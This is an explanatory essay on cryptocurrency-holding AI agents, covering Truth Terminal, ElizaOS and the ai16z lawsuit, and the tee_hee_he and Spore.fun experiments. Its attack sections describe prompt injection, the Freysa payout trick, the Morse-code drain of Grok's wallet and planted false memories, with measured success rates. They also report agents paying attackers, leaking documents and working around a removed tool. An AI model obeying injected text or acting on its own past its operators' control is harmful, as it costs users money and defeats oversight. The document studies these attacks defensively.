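Strangers also tried to influence the bot directly. They made thousands of coins in its honour, wrote to it constantly and donated tokens in the hope of a mention. Pirate Wires reports that it once posted about a coin after someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey would have approved that post himself if he was approving every post at that point. He eventually added a filter that reduced the bot's exchanges about cryptocurrency, which suggests that human approval alone had not been enough or had become too much work.

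Ayrey told Agnew that early conversations with the model, which had been trained on his own chats, had kept him from sleeping and brought on "a bit of an existential crisis", partly because its replies were so closely tailored to him.

### Custodian or owner

Ayrey does not claim that the model acted alone. Asked about agents, he told Agnew that he was unsure what the agent was in this case. It might be the model, which had persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf" by being funny, the ideas, which had led strangers to issue coins, or the bot, whose output he was selecting. He compared the bot's speech to a teenage boy's and its reasoning to a toddler's.

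The claim about persuasion has some merit, since GOAT would not have been created without the model's output. But a novel or a slogan can have the same kind of effect, and the description omits how much Ayrey had arranged in advance. He chose the training data, connected the account and decided which of the model's appeals to publish. Protos stresses that he could also change the model's code or shut it down at any time.

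In January 2025, Ayrey tried to give the bot a separate legal existence by setting up a foundation, the Truth Collective, through which it can enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. Pirate Wires calls this a step towards legal personhood and describes Ayrey as "committed to the bit" of treating the bot as sovereign. In such an arrangement, the foundation is the legal person, and the people who run it sign the contracts and control the keys. The foundation might still protect the money better than a private wallet would if its custodians were independent of Ayrey and could refuse him.

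That independence would matter because Ayrey's interests are difficult to separate from the bot's supposed wishes. He told Pirate Wires that Truth Terminal had repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money, though nothing in the profile suggests that he accepted it. He also hoped that, once the bot had grown out of its "teenagehood", it would choose to invest in his research company, Upward Spiral, and take a seat on the board. Upward Spiral was meanwhile training the model to be more generous and cooperative. If the bot does choose to invest, Ayrey will have helped to train it and may well have selected its answer, whereas a human ward's guardian would normally need someone else's permission for such a transaction.

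## ElizaOS and ai16z: the code, the token and the lawsuit

Two weeks after the GOAT coin appeared, the developer Shaw Walters launched ai16z, a cryptocurrency fund advertised as being managed by Marc AIndreessen, an AI version of Marc Andreessen. The fund's name was a play on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Ten weeks later the fund's token had a market capitalisation of about $2.6 billion. In April 2026 a buyer of the token sued Walters, alleging among other things that people had been doing the work of the supposedly autonomous investor.

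People have used the name ai16z for several different things. ElizaOS, originally called Eliza, is open-source software for building agents. Walters's company, Eliza Labs, leads its development. The ai16z fund was a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group whose members pool money and vote with tokens. "Autonomous" here refers to rules written into blockchain software, not to AI. The public bought and sold the ai16z token. The software could be useful even if no AI ever managed the fund, and the token's price could rise or fall sharply without any change in the software.

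### The parts of an ElizaOS agent

*Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework's runtime, the program that carries out the agent loop. The developer gives it a character file containing the agent's invented biography, personality, writing style and knowledge it can draw on. The file also sets the model provider. In the paper's shortest example, a single line names Anthropic, and a developer could name OpenAI or a service that runs Llama instead. An operator cut off by one company could therefore switch to another mainly by changing this setting.

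ElizaOS also uses "provider" in an unrelated sense, for code that adds current information to the prompt. For example, one provider supplies the time, another supplies the contents of a wallet, and a third uses recent messages to calculate how bored the agent should be with a conversation. Actions are the things the agent can do beyond chatting, such as generating an image or placing an order to buy a token. Evaluators check a conversation for facts worth keeping and track progress towards goals.

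The information that evaluators extract goes into the agent's memory, a database that the runtime searches for entries similar in meaning to the current message. This memory lets an agent recognise someone it talked to weeks ago, but researchers later planted false memories in ElizaOS agents and so misdirected their payments. Developers add abilities through plugins, which are bundles of actions, providers and evaluators. The most important one here connects an agent to Solana, the blockchain on which ai16z and many memecoins traded.

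### From a message to a transaction

Suppose someone on the chat service Discord asks an ElizaOS agent to swap some SOL, Solana's own currency, for a memecoin. The agent's Discord client passes the message to the runtime, which saves it and assembles a prompt from the character's description, the recent conversation, any relevant memories and the providers' information, including the wallet's balance. The model replies with text and the name of an action, here EXECUTE_SWAP. The action has alternative names, such as TRADE_TOKENS, so that the runtime can match requests with different wording.

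The runtime then runs the code for that action. In Gao and colleagues' example, the code looks up a trust score for the proposed swap and stops if the score is below a minimum. Otherwise it just returns "true", because the paper leaves out the trade itself. A working version has to get a price, sign a transaction with the wallet's private key and send it to Solana through a server whose address is in the agent's settings. Another setting limits slippage, which is how much the price may worsen while the trade goes through. After the network confirms the transaction, the agent can report the result on Discord.

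No step in this sequence requires a person's approval, but a developer can add an approval step almost anywhere because the framework is ordinary TypeScript. Gao and colleagues list human involvement among its features. A developer could also skip the model and call the trading function directly. Trades made in any of these ways would look the same on the blockchain. The code therefore proves that an ElizaOS agent could trade by itself, but not how often any agent did.

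The paper reports fairly modest abilities for the agents as of January 2025. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants, three ElizaOS agents voting on each answer scored 19%, compared with 5% for Auto-GPT and the 29% that the paper lists for GPT-4o. The paper gives no results for trading. It describes three stages of development for cryptocurrency agents and places ElizaOS between the first and the second. Agents would plan and carry out tasks without human intervention in the third stage, which the developers expected to reach within a few years. Walters was one of the paper's two lead authors, and it came out the same month that the token of his supposedly AI-run fund peaked.

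As evidence of adoption, Gao and colleagues report that the projects building agents on ElizaOS had a combined market capitalisation of more than $20 billion. This figure mostly reflects token prices during a boom. The number of agents in regular use, or of transactions they made, would have been better evidence.

### Who managed the money

Walters launched the fund on 24 October 2024 on Daos.fun, a website for raising investment funds. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) explains that investors there bought tokens in a fund and its creator traded with their money for a set period. For ai16z, the period was one year. If the fund did well, investors could exchange their tokens for its assets or sell them to someone else.

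The AI was supposed to take advice from the fund's members. Someone who held enough tokens could recommend a coin and state how confident they were. The software would then simulate the trade and adjust that person's trust score, penalizing bad advice more heavily if they had been confident. Members with higher scores and larger holdings would have more influence. So even the finished system would have depended heavily on human tips, some from people who already owned the coin they were recommending. A project page, elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, acknowledges that members might game the system or collude.

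Buyers could find very different descriptions of how much the AI was already doing. The fund's page on Daos.fun called it an "AI VC fund, fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". The launch statement, elizaOS's *Introducing ai16z* (2024), which bore the AI's signature, promised "a high degree of autonomy" in the early stages but called the path to full autonomy incremental. A day later, the team's notes on a live audio discussion, ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), said the bot could already write posts and reply to people without human input, apart from occasional repairs. It was not yet trading, and the notes promised that "Human intervention will be minimized" when it did.

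elizaOS's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), a summary of another discussion two days later, divides the work on trading into phases. The team would test the infrastructure, then let the AI trade with imaginary money, and only then give it real assets. At that point the agents ran on test servers and developers' own computers. The team hoped to move them later into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not meant to read or change. The private keys would be created inside it, so that no developer would have a copy.

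Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*, published at the end of October, concluded that humans were doing the trading for every fund on Daos.fun. It noted that Walters owned ai16z and that a person held the private keys to its wallet, but it does not identify any trade a person made. The project's own notes are stronger evidence, because the team had an incentive to make the AI sound independent and still described live trading as a future step. The claim that an AI "fully managed" the fund was false when the fund launched.

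Later events are less clear. In mid-December, Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind ‘ai16z’ AI agent project* still described the fund's assets as "set to be traded" by the bot. By about the end of January 2025, elizaOS's web page *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* was advertising "the first DAO led by AI agents" and describing autonomous trading in the present tense.

The undated *Marc AIndreeson* page gives the most concrete account of real trades. It says the AI would at first make only simulated trades, then describes a "liquidation phase" in which the fund sold some of its holdings under fixed rules. If less than $500,000 of a coin had changed hands in the past day, the fund sold at most $500 of it every five hours, or about $2,400 a day. If trading was heavier, it sold an amount equal to 20–40% of each incoming purchase. About 70% of the profits went into buying ai16z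 tokens, and the fund had bought more than 200,000 of them.

These sales may well have been automatic, but a short program with no language model could have made them, so they are poor evidence that an AI was choosing investments as the fund had advertised. The purchases also supported the price of the fund's own token, which would have pleased its holders even if the token was a bad investment.

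People made at least some of the fund's decisions. elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for 31 January, a daily summary of the project's discussions, records an argument about coins that partner projects had donated to the fund. The treasury had sold some of them, and Walters cancelled a proposal to sell more after people objected. elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for 30 January reports that partners were debating better controls over the treasury, including a wallet that needs several people's signatures.

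Members also worried about what those people were doing. In June 2025, elizaOS's *Council Briefing* (2025) reported claims that 40 million tokens of DegenAI, another of the project's coins, had been moved from the treasury to a personal wallet, followed by sales. The briefing does not establish whether they were true.

An AI may still have chosen some trades in 2025. To find out how many, an investigator would have to match the wallet's trades to the model's outputs, the program's logs and a record of who could sign transactions.

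### What the token was worth

The fund's first assets were mostly DegenAI tokens, a large amount of which the project had moved into the fund. DegenAI was the coin of an aggressive trading character that Walters had also created. The fund's 1% management fee would go towards buying more DegenAI. Investors who thought they were backing an AI's choices were therefore largely buying exposure to another of the founder's coins.

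The Block put the fund's assets at about $1 million on 27 October 2024. By then Andreessen had posted a screenshot of the bot's profile with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN", and the token's market capitalisation had briefly reached $96.6 million before falling by almost half. At that peak, buyers were paying nearly $100 for each dollar of the fund's assets. Protos seems to have mistaken the token's capitalisation for the fund's assets when it reported that the fund had lost two-thirds of its assets in a day, from a peak of about $96 million to $37 million.

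The price soon recovered. Blockworks reported a capitalisation of over $800 million in mid-December, when Eliza Labs gave Stanford University more than $250,000 for research on AI agents. The capitalisation reached $1.5 billion on 28 December, according to Lim's *AI16z Surpasses $1 Billion Market Cap as it Considers Memecoin Launchpad*. The token peaked on 2 January 2025 at about $2.47, with a capitalisation of more than $2.6 billion, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, a summary of the later lawsuit. Other reports put the peak capitalisation at $2.4 billion or $2.5 billion.

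Around the end of that month, the project's website listed the fund's assets at more than $25 million, or about 1% of the token's peak capitalisation. Some buyers were presumably betting on ElizaOS's popularity, but the software was free, and the lawsuit alleges that it produced no revenue.

The token fell 39% in the eight days after its peak and was down 92% by March. On 28 January, Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm said on a podcast that the firm had demanded a name change. Walters renamed the project ElizaOS soon afterwards. By the time Eliza Labs sued X for suspending its accounts, the token's market capitalisation was about $100 million, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X*.

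In October and November 2025, the project replaced the ai16z token with a new one called ELIZAOS and increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. ClaimDepot's summary of the lawsuit says that existing holders received only 60% of the new supply, which works out at six new tokens for each old one. They needed ten to keep their share of the total, so someone who held 1% of the old tokens would have ended up with 0.6% of the new ones. The lawsuit alleges that the other 40% went to undisclosed private investors (15%), the team and contributors (10%), and entities that the defendants controlled.

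The new supply also makes the prices of the old and new tokens hard to compare. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives the price of ELIZAOS in April 2026 as about $0.00055, which implies a capitalisation of roughly $6 million. The six new tokens that replaced each old one were together worth about a third of a cent, 99.9% less than the old token at its peak.

In August 2026, The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the value at about $305,000. This figure may cover only the old ai16z tokens that holders had never exchanged, since ELIZAOS would have had to lose another 95% in less than four months to fall that far. In either case, someone who had bought at the peak and never sold had lost nearly everything.

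### The class action

Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, filed the lawsuit in federal court in New York on 20 April 2026, through Burwick Law. The defendants were Eliza Labs, Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the DAO and 50 unnamed parties. Pikabea proposed to represent everyone who had bought the token between its launch and the day of the filing. According to ClaimDepot's summary, the complaint made four claims under the consumer protection and advertising laws of New York and California, one for negligent misrepresentation and one for unjust enrichment.

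The complaint alleged that the defendants had sold the public an autonomous AI investor that people actually operated by hand. ClaimDepot's summary cites the October 2024 Protos article as support, but that article appeared within a week of the launch, and the suit covers almost 18 months. The project's notes support the allegation for the first few days, and its treasury disputes show that people were still making some decisions in January 2025, but none of this shows that people made every trade.

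According to Blockport, the complaint also alleged that the core technology did not exist as represented. The claim is much more convincing about the AI investor than about ElizaOS, whose code was public and which other developers used to build agents.

The complaint also alleged that the defendants had used Andreessen's name and that of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, without permission to make the project look credible, and that a single post by Andreessen sent the token's capitalisation to $80 million. Andreessen's jokes about the bot were not an endorsement by his firm, but they could easily have led buyers to think he approved. The project's website carried a long notice denying any connection with the firm. However, the version with that notice also answers questions about the later change of name, so it is weak evidence of what buyers saw in October 2024.

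The complaint's allegations of insider dealing begin in November 2024, when Walters said publicly that the project would not create a new coin. He had allegedly been working on one for at least two weeks. He released it on 19 November under the name ELIZA, and its capitalisation passed $80 million within an hour. An existing coin called eliza fell about 87%. The complaint says a wallet linked to a partner known as Logan sold its holdings just before Walters's announcement. It also lists three sales by alleged insiders, totalling almost $10 million, and a trader who had made $39 million by 11 January 2025. The trader's profit alone is not evidence of wrongdoing, because someone who bought early and sold near the top could have made it without inside information.

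The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets that had lost money, though, as with GOAT, the number of people may differ from the number of wallets. A loss also does not show that the owner believed in the AI investor, since some buyers may have known they were gambling on a joke.

### Walters's defence and the settlement

Walters called the claim "ridiculous" in a post quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), but said the project could not afford to fight it. He said it had settled by handing over the remaining treasury and its other available funds. The foundation behind the token was closing, he said, and holders should expect no further support. He planned to keep working on the open-source software and never again attach a token to it.

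He also denied cheating anyone. Sandmark's *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* quotes him as saying that he once had $25 million in his wallet and could have sold it, but held on while it fell to zero. If true, this would be good evidence that he did not set out to take the buyers' money, though he could not have got close to $25 million by selling quickly. Project members had discussed in January 2025 how little money was available for trading compared with the token's capitalisation. His losses also don't show whether an AI managed the fund, and Sandmark notes that the insider-dealing allegations were mainly about other people's wallets.

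The case was dismissed in July 2026, with prejudice for Pikabea, who cannot bring the same claims again, and without prejudice for the proposed class, so other buyers can still sue. There may be little left for them to recover if Walters did hand over everything the project had.

The case settled before any court ruled on whether the AI investor was fake. A settlement is not an admission, and a defendant without money may settle even a weak case. If the case had continued, Pikabea's lawyers could have demanded the agent's logs, the team's messages and the names of everyone who could sign for the treasury. Those records might have shown which trades, if any, the AI had made by itself.

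## Agents that hold money: attack tests and actual losses

An agent that can spend money may lose it because an outsider persuades the model to pay, plants false entries in the agent's stored memory, or steals the operator's access. The agent may also make a mistake. Researchers have measured persuasion and false memories in controlled attacks, some on ElizaOS agents. The evidence on stolen access and mistakes comes mostly from reports of actual losses.

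### Persuading the model to pay

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, began with a crude attack. They gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and a wallet, then replied to it from another X account, asking it to send 0.001 ether (about $2) to "my other account". The agent sent it, first on a test network where the coins are worthless and then with real money.

ElizaOS keeps private keys inside its plugin code, so the model never handled the wallet's key. The money was still at risk because the model's output determined when the plugin paid. The researchers stopped this attack by marking text from strangers as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

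Four months earlier, the developers of Freysa had turned the same weakness into a public game. From 22 November 2024, anyone could pay to send messages to an agent that held a pot of cryptocurrency and had orders not to release it. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, the price rose 0.78% with each message, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* reports that 195 players made 482 attempts and that the last message cost $449.22.

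The winner, known as p0pular.eth, misled the model about what its payment function was for and then offered a small donation. The model called the function, and the program paid out the whole pot of $47,316.05. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* puts the value at around $45,000 and describes the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model reads.

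The game ended with the first success in 482 attempts, and the winning message might well have worked again, so the result doesn't mean the agent was 99.8% secure. Freysa's public instructions and source code gave the players an unusual advantage, but the code of ElizaOS and OpenClaw is also public.

A loss outside any game followed in May 2026, involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, a program that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on command. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's X account. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker used a message in Morse code to take 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000 on paper, from the wallet.

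CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs what probably happened, although the attacker's message is gone. Grok translated the Morse code in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order to pay. If so, the attacker only needed Grok to translate the message and did not have to persuade it to approve the payment. Bankr made the worse mistake by treating every post from Grok's account as an instruction from the wallet's owner. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr said about 80% of the funds had come back and the rest was in dispute.

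### False memories

Patlan and colleagues found that the defence protecting the ElizaOS agent from a stranger's request failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. In that case, no warning in the prompt stopped the agent from paying an attacker on X. ElizaOS stored conversations from every user and app in one database and added some of them to later prompts, so the earlier transfer made the attacker's request look normal.

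The researchers then posed as an ordinary user on Discord and got the agent to save a made-up exchange about transfers. When a different user later asked the agent on X to send some ether, the agent sent it to the researchers' address. In another test, the researchers edited an agent's database directly. This had the same effect, but a real attacker would first have to break into the database. Both transfers took place on test networks.

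A malicious message normally drops out of the prompt when the conversation ends, but a false memory persists because the program builds each new prompt partly from saved records. Whenever the program retrieves the false record, the record appears in the prompt as part of the agent's own history, usually with no note of who supplied it. Restarting the agent or switching to another model doesn't remove the record, so somebody has to notice it and delete it.

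To measure how often models act on such records, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of 135 simulated cryptocurrency tasks with 564 attacks. They tested four models with three sets of instructions: a default set, one with security warnings, and one that required the user's confirmation before any transaction. All three sets marked retrieved text as data. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, as a share of 390 attacks on trading tasks.

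| Model | Prompt injection, default | Prompt injection, with warnings | False memory, default | False memory, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 55% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 22% | 96% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 12% | 79% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.8% | 0.3% | 74% | 57% |

Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories still worked in 55% of all its tests. Requiring confirmation reduced the success rate of false memories on trading tasks to between 36% and 54%, but it also prevented much of the legitimate work. GPT-4o completed 11 of the 78 ordinary trading tasks under that rule, compared with 68 under the default instructions, probably because the simulation had no user to confirm anything. An unleashed agent would often have no user to do so either.

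These rates apply only once the attacker has planted the record. The benchmark inserted false entries directly into the text the model received as its memory, so it did not test whether an attacker could get them saved and retrieved. This makes false memories look more effective relative to prompt injection than they would be in practice.

Retraining worked much better than warnings. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on about 2,200 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 harmless ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% (103 of 121) to 1.7% (2 of 121), and the model still did its ordinary tasks. However, the tests used single-step tasks and attacks that resembled those in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training could look for a different kind of attack.

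Shaw Walters replied that suitable access control would reduce the risk, according to HEAL Security's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots*, a summary of Ars Technica's reporting. Patlan answered that the attack could defeat defences based on users' roles. Walters is right that a stranger who cannot trigger a payment can do less damage. But in the Discord test an innocent user asked for the transfer, so checking that user's permissions would not have helped. Keeping each user's memories separate would have blocked that route.

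Studies published in 2026 found the same weakness in other frameworks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps that the earlier benchmark had skipped, using 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes. The attack text was in material such as web pages, emails and files. On average, the attacker's instruction reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Once there, it affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Combining the two steps for each type of attack gives an average success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

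Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the frameworks. Hermes saves information more readily and adds saved memory to the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves an entry only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes's approach also helps an agent with long tasks, so making memory safer may make it less useful.

The models have also changed since 2025. In October 2026, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 versions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with simulated email tools. A planted document told the agent to copy emails to an outside address. Seven versions leaked a sensitive document to that address in at least nine out of ten runs, and another eleven did so less often. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the instruction. The attack was easier than most real ones would be, because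 the user had asked the agent to look up company rules and save them.

When the user asked only for a draft, three of the models in Leong's test leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they also almost never sent any email. When Leong asked them to send one, GPT-5.4 leaked the document in 20 of 20 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 and GPT-5.6-sol in 5. An agent may therefore hold a false instruction for weeks without doing harm, until somebody gives it a task that involves sending something.

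No general fix has appeared. The best of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught 68% of attacks, but only 43% of those that looked like useful facts and contained no explicit command. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested attacks arriving by email and found that they worked to some extent on every model and framework it covered, and that existing defences reduced them but did not stop them. Leong stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models by removing the tool for recalling saved facts, which also makes the memory much less useful. In further tests, some models worked around the missing tool by finding the original document again.

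### Stolen access: AIXBT

AIXBT is a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X. On 18 March 2025 it lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The account's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into the dashboard used to run the bot, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The money came from what the project called a simulation wallet, used for model portfolios.

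The Block's report also says that AIXBT sent the money after two "malicious replies", and suggests that the attacker may have persuaded the bot to pay. The two accounts are consistent if the intruder used the dashboard to send the bot instructions that it then carried out. In that case the model did produce the payment, but only because the program treated the attacker's instructions as the operator's.

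The maintainer had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a stolen login hurts an AI trader's reputation less than a model that strangers can prompt into sending them money. The team published no detailed technical account, and the blockchain can't show how the attacker got in. Still, the explanation is plausible. Patlan and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which hackers altered the character files of agents on Virtuals, the platform AIXBT ran on, to make the agents promote fraudulent coins.

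The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys. AIXBT's own token fell by more than 21% that day, so its holders probably lost far more on paper than the thief took.

### Plain error: Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he wanted it to turn the money into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers created a memecoin named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

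Then the agent's session crashed. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traces the crash to a tool name over the model provider's 200-character limit. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts before shortening a long history, but the crash prevented that step. In a new session, the agent read its old logs and picked up the habit of giving money away, but did not learn that it already owned about 52 million tokens.

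An X user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. The request was a fairly transparent attempt at persuasion, but it asked for an ordinary gift and would have got one without the agent's error. The agent made that error because it had no memory of the tokens it already held, not because anyone had planted a false memory.

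Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that observers instead suspected a misplaced decimal point. Pash's explanation fits better, because a decimal error would be unlikely to produce a transfer of the agent's entire holding.

Sources put the number of tokens at 52 million to 53 million but differ more on their value. SolanaFloor and Whale Alert put it at about $441,000 and Pash at roughly $450,000, while *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives about $250,000. The higher figures are more likely to be right. If 5% of the supply was worth $441,000, the whole supply was worth about $8.8 million, which is consistent with the $11.2 million capitalisation that SolanaFloor reported after the price had risen by about a third.

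SolanaFloor says the recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, or 9% of their paper value, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. Whale Alert also gives the $40,000 figure but says it came from selling only some of the tokens, so the recipient may have made more from the rest.

Pash's own loss was closer to $40,000 than to the $450,000 in his title, because he had paid nothing for most of the tokens and could not have sold them quickly for much more than the recipient did. He may even have come out ahead. The mistake attracted publicity, the coin's price rose, and trading fees helped bring the agent's wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Some traders suspected a stunt, which would have cost him little. The public ledger shows the transfer but not whether it was deliberate. But Pash's account of the crash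 is detailed and makes him look careless, since he admits that he was running an old version of OpenClaw and that a fix already existed.

### What greater autonomy makes worse

Greater autonomy makes persuasion, false memories and errors more dangerous because it removes the person who might question a payment before it goes out. A human reviewer would probably have refused to approve a gift of 52 million tokens to a stranger.

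False memories are probably the problem that worsens fastest as an agent runs longer. Over months, an agent reads more untrusted text, saves more of it and has more occasions to act on it, while its operator is less likely to read through the records. Long runs also bring more crashes and restarts like the one that led to Lobstar Wilde's mistake.

Limiting an agent's freedom does not stop a thief who has the operator's login or the wallet's key from taking the money. An operator could remove this risk by giving up all access, but could then no longer respond to a theft as AIXBT's team did, by pausing the dashboard and moving the keys.

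Controls outside the model can limit losses without a person approving every payment. Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses, or confirmation of risky transactions through a separate channel. Allen and colleagues also call for defences in the surrounding system, arguing that guardrails on a model's inputs and outputs will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy. An approved list would have stopped all of Lobstar Wilde's gifts to strangers. A $1,000 cap on each payment, enforced by the wallet software and not just stated in the prompt, would have allowed the usual gifts and blocked the disastrous one. The cap would do little against a thief who had the private key, or against many small thefts.

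No one knows how often agents lose money in practice. The attack tests measure how often attacks chosen by researchers succeed against agents the researchers set up, and real attackers may be less skilled or more persistent. Reports of losses show that such failures happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they leave out the agents that kept their money safe. Spectacular cases are also more likely to be reported. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have received far less attention if the headlines had put it at $40,000.

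None of these reported losses involved a planted memory, the attack that researchers have studied most closely. Criminals may find it easier to steal a password or write a cunning message. But a theft through a planted memory would also be harder to recognise, because the transfer would follow a genuine user's request and the victim might blame a mistyped address.

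## Field experiments with agents meant to own and fund themselves

From late 2024, some developers tried to give up their power over an agent. Some locked its passwords inside sealed hardware, and others made it pay for its own computing. An agent that alone knows its passwords may still depend on a person to pay its bills, and the owner of an agent that covers its own costs may still know the password to its account.

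### Sealing an account and a wallet

In 2024, developers from Nous Research and the cryptocurrency groups Teleport and Flashbots released an agent that posted on X as tee_hee_he. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, Nous Research's description of the project, begins with bots like Truth Terminal, whose operator approved its posts. Outsiders could not tell which decisions the person behind such a bot was making. Nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password, so the developers arranged never to know the account's password rather than just promise to leave the account alone.

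They ran the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of sealed processor area that the ai16z team had also hoped to use. The wallet was the easy part, since the program generated the private key inside the TEE and never sent it out. The X account was harder, because anyone who controls the linked email address or phone number can reset the password. The program took over the account in four steps:

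1. The developers gave it the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery options. The program checked that this account had none, then replaced the password with one generated inside the TEE.
2. It logged in to X through its own browser, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all existing sessions, so that a developer who was already logged in could not go on posting.
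4. It obtained an access token for reading, posting and sending direct messages, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes.

The program used remote attestation to show outsiders that this had happened. The hardware issues a certificate containing a fingerprint of the software in the TEE, with a signature that can be traced to Intel, the manufacturer. Anyone can build the published code, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the certificate. The program produced its certificate immediately after changing the password and included the name of the X account, so a match meant that this code had taken over this account. Nous Research's post made this harder to check because it had the word "TODO" where it should have linked to the certificate, the packaged program and the virtual machine, although it did link to a fingerprint at the end.

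The seal lasted seven days, after which the program printed the credentials in a log so that the developers could recover the account or hand it to another agent. Followers then had to trust the developers again unless the developers repeated the procedure.

Even during those seven days, several parties could have stopped the agent. The developers could not log in to the virtual machine, but they could have switched off the one computer it ran on. X could have suspended the account. The model ran outside the TEE, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Nous Research does not name the model, but says that the developers trusted OpenRouter to run their requests faithfully. OpenRouter could have cut the agent off or altered the replies, and the certificate would have looked the same. The email provider was probably another weak point,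 since a company that runs a mail server can usually read incoming mail, including password-reset messages.

For a week, tee_hee_he offered much better evidence of who was posting than an operator's word, but little evidence that the agent was independent in a broader sense. The developers had written the code and the prompt, picked the model and fixed the posting schedule. Nous Research's post calls an agent without such a certificate "just a sophisticated puppet", but running without human intervention doesn't make an agent independent in that broader sense. The agent also had no obvious way to earn money. Its wallet could send and receive ether, but the developers disavowed any connection with a token, and presumably they paid for the machine and the model themselves.

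### Spore.fun's family tree

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, whose software ran tee_hee_he's sealed machine, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They advertised it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent was an ElizaOS program running in one of Phala's TEEs, with its own X account and wallet. It issued a memecoin on pump.fun, promoted the coin on X and was supposed to pay for its computing out of the proceeds.

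If the coin's valuation reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The program copied the agent's settings, made random changes to details such as how often it posted, and launched a new agent with its own coin. An agent that did not reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and send any remaining money to a common treasury.

In *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, 16,268 of them replies to other accounts. They also traced the agents' coins on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

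The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants had stopped and only the original was still running. Its coin had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072.

For a family to last, each member must leave at least one child on average. Adam and Eve's generation averaged three children per agent, the next two-thirds, the third a quarter, and the last none. Hu and Rong do not give a cause of death for every agent, but they mention a "meme-coin winter". A slump would explain the pattern, because all of the agents sold the same kind of product to the same speculators and so were likely to fail at about the same time.

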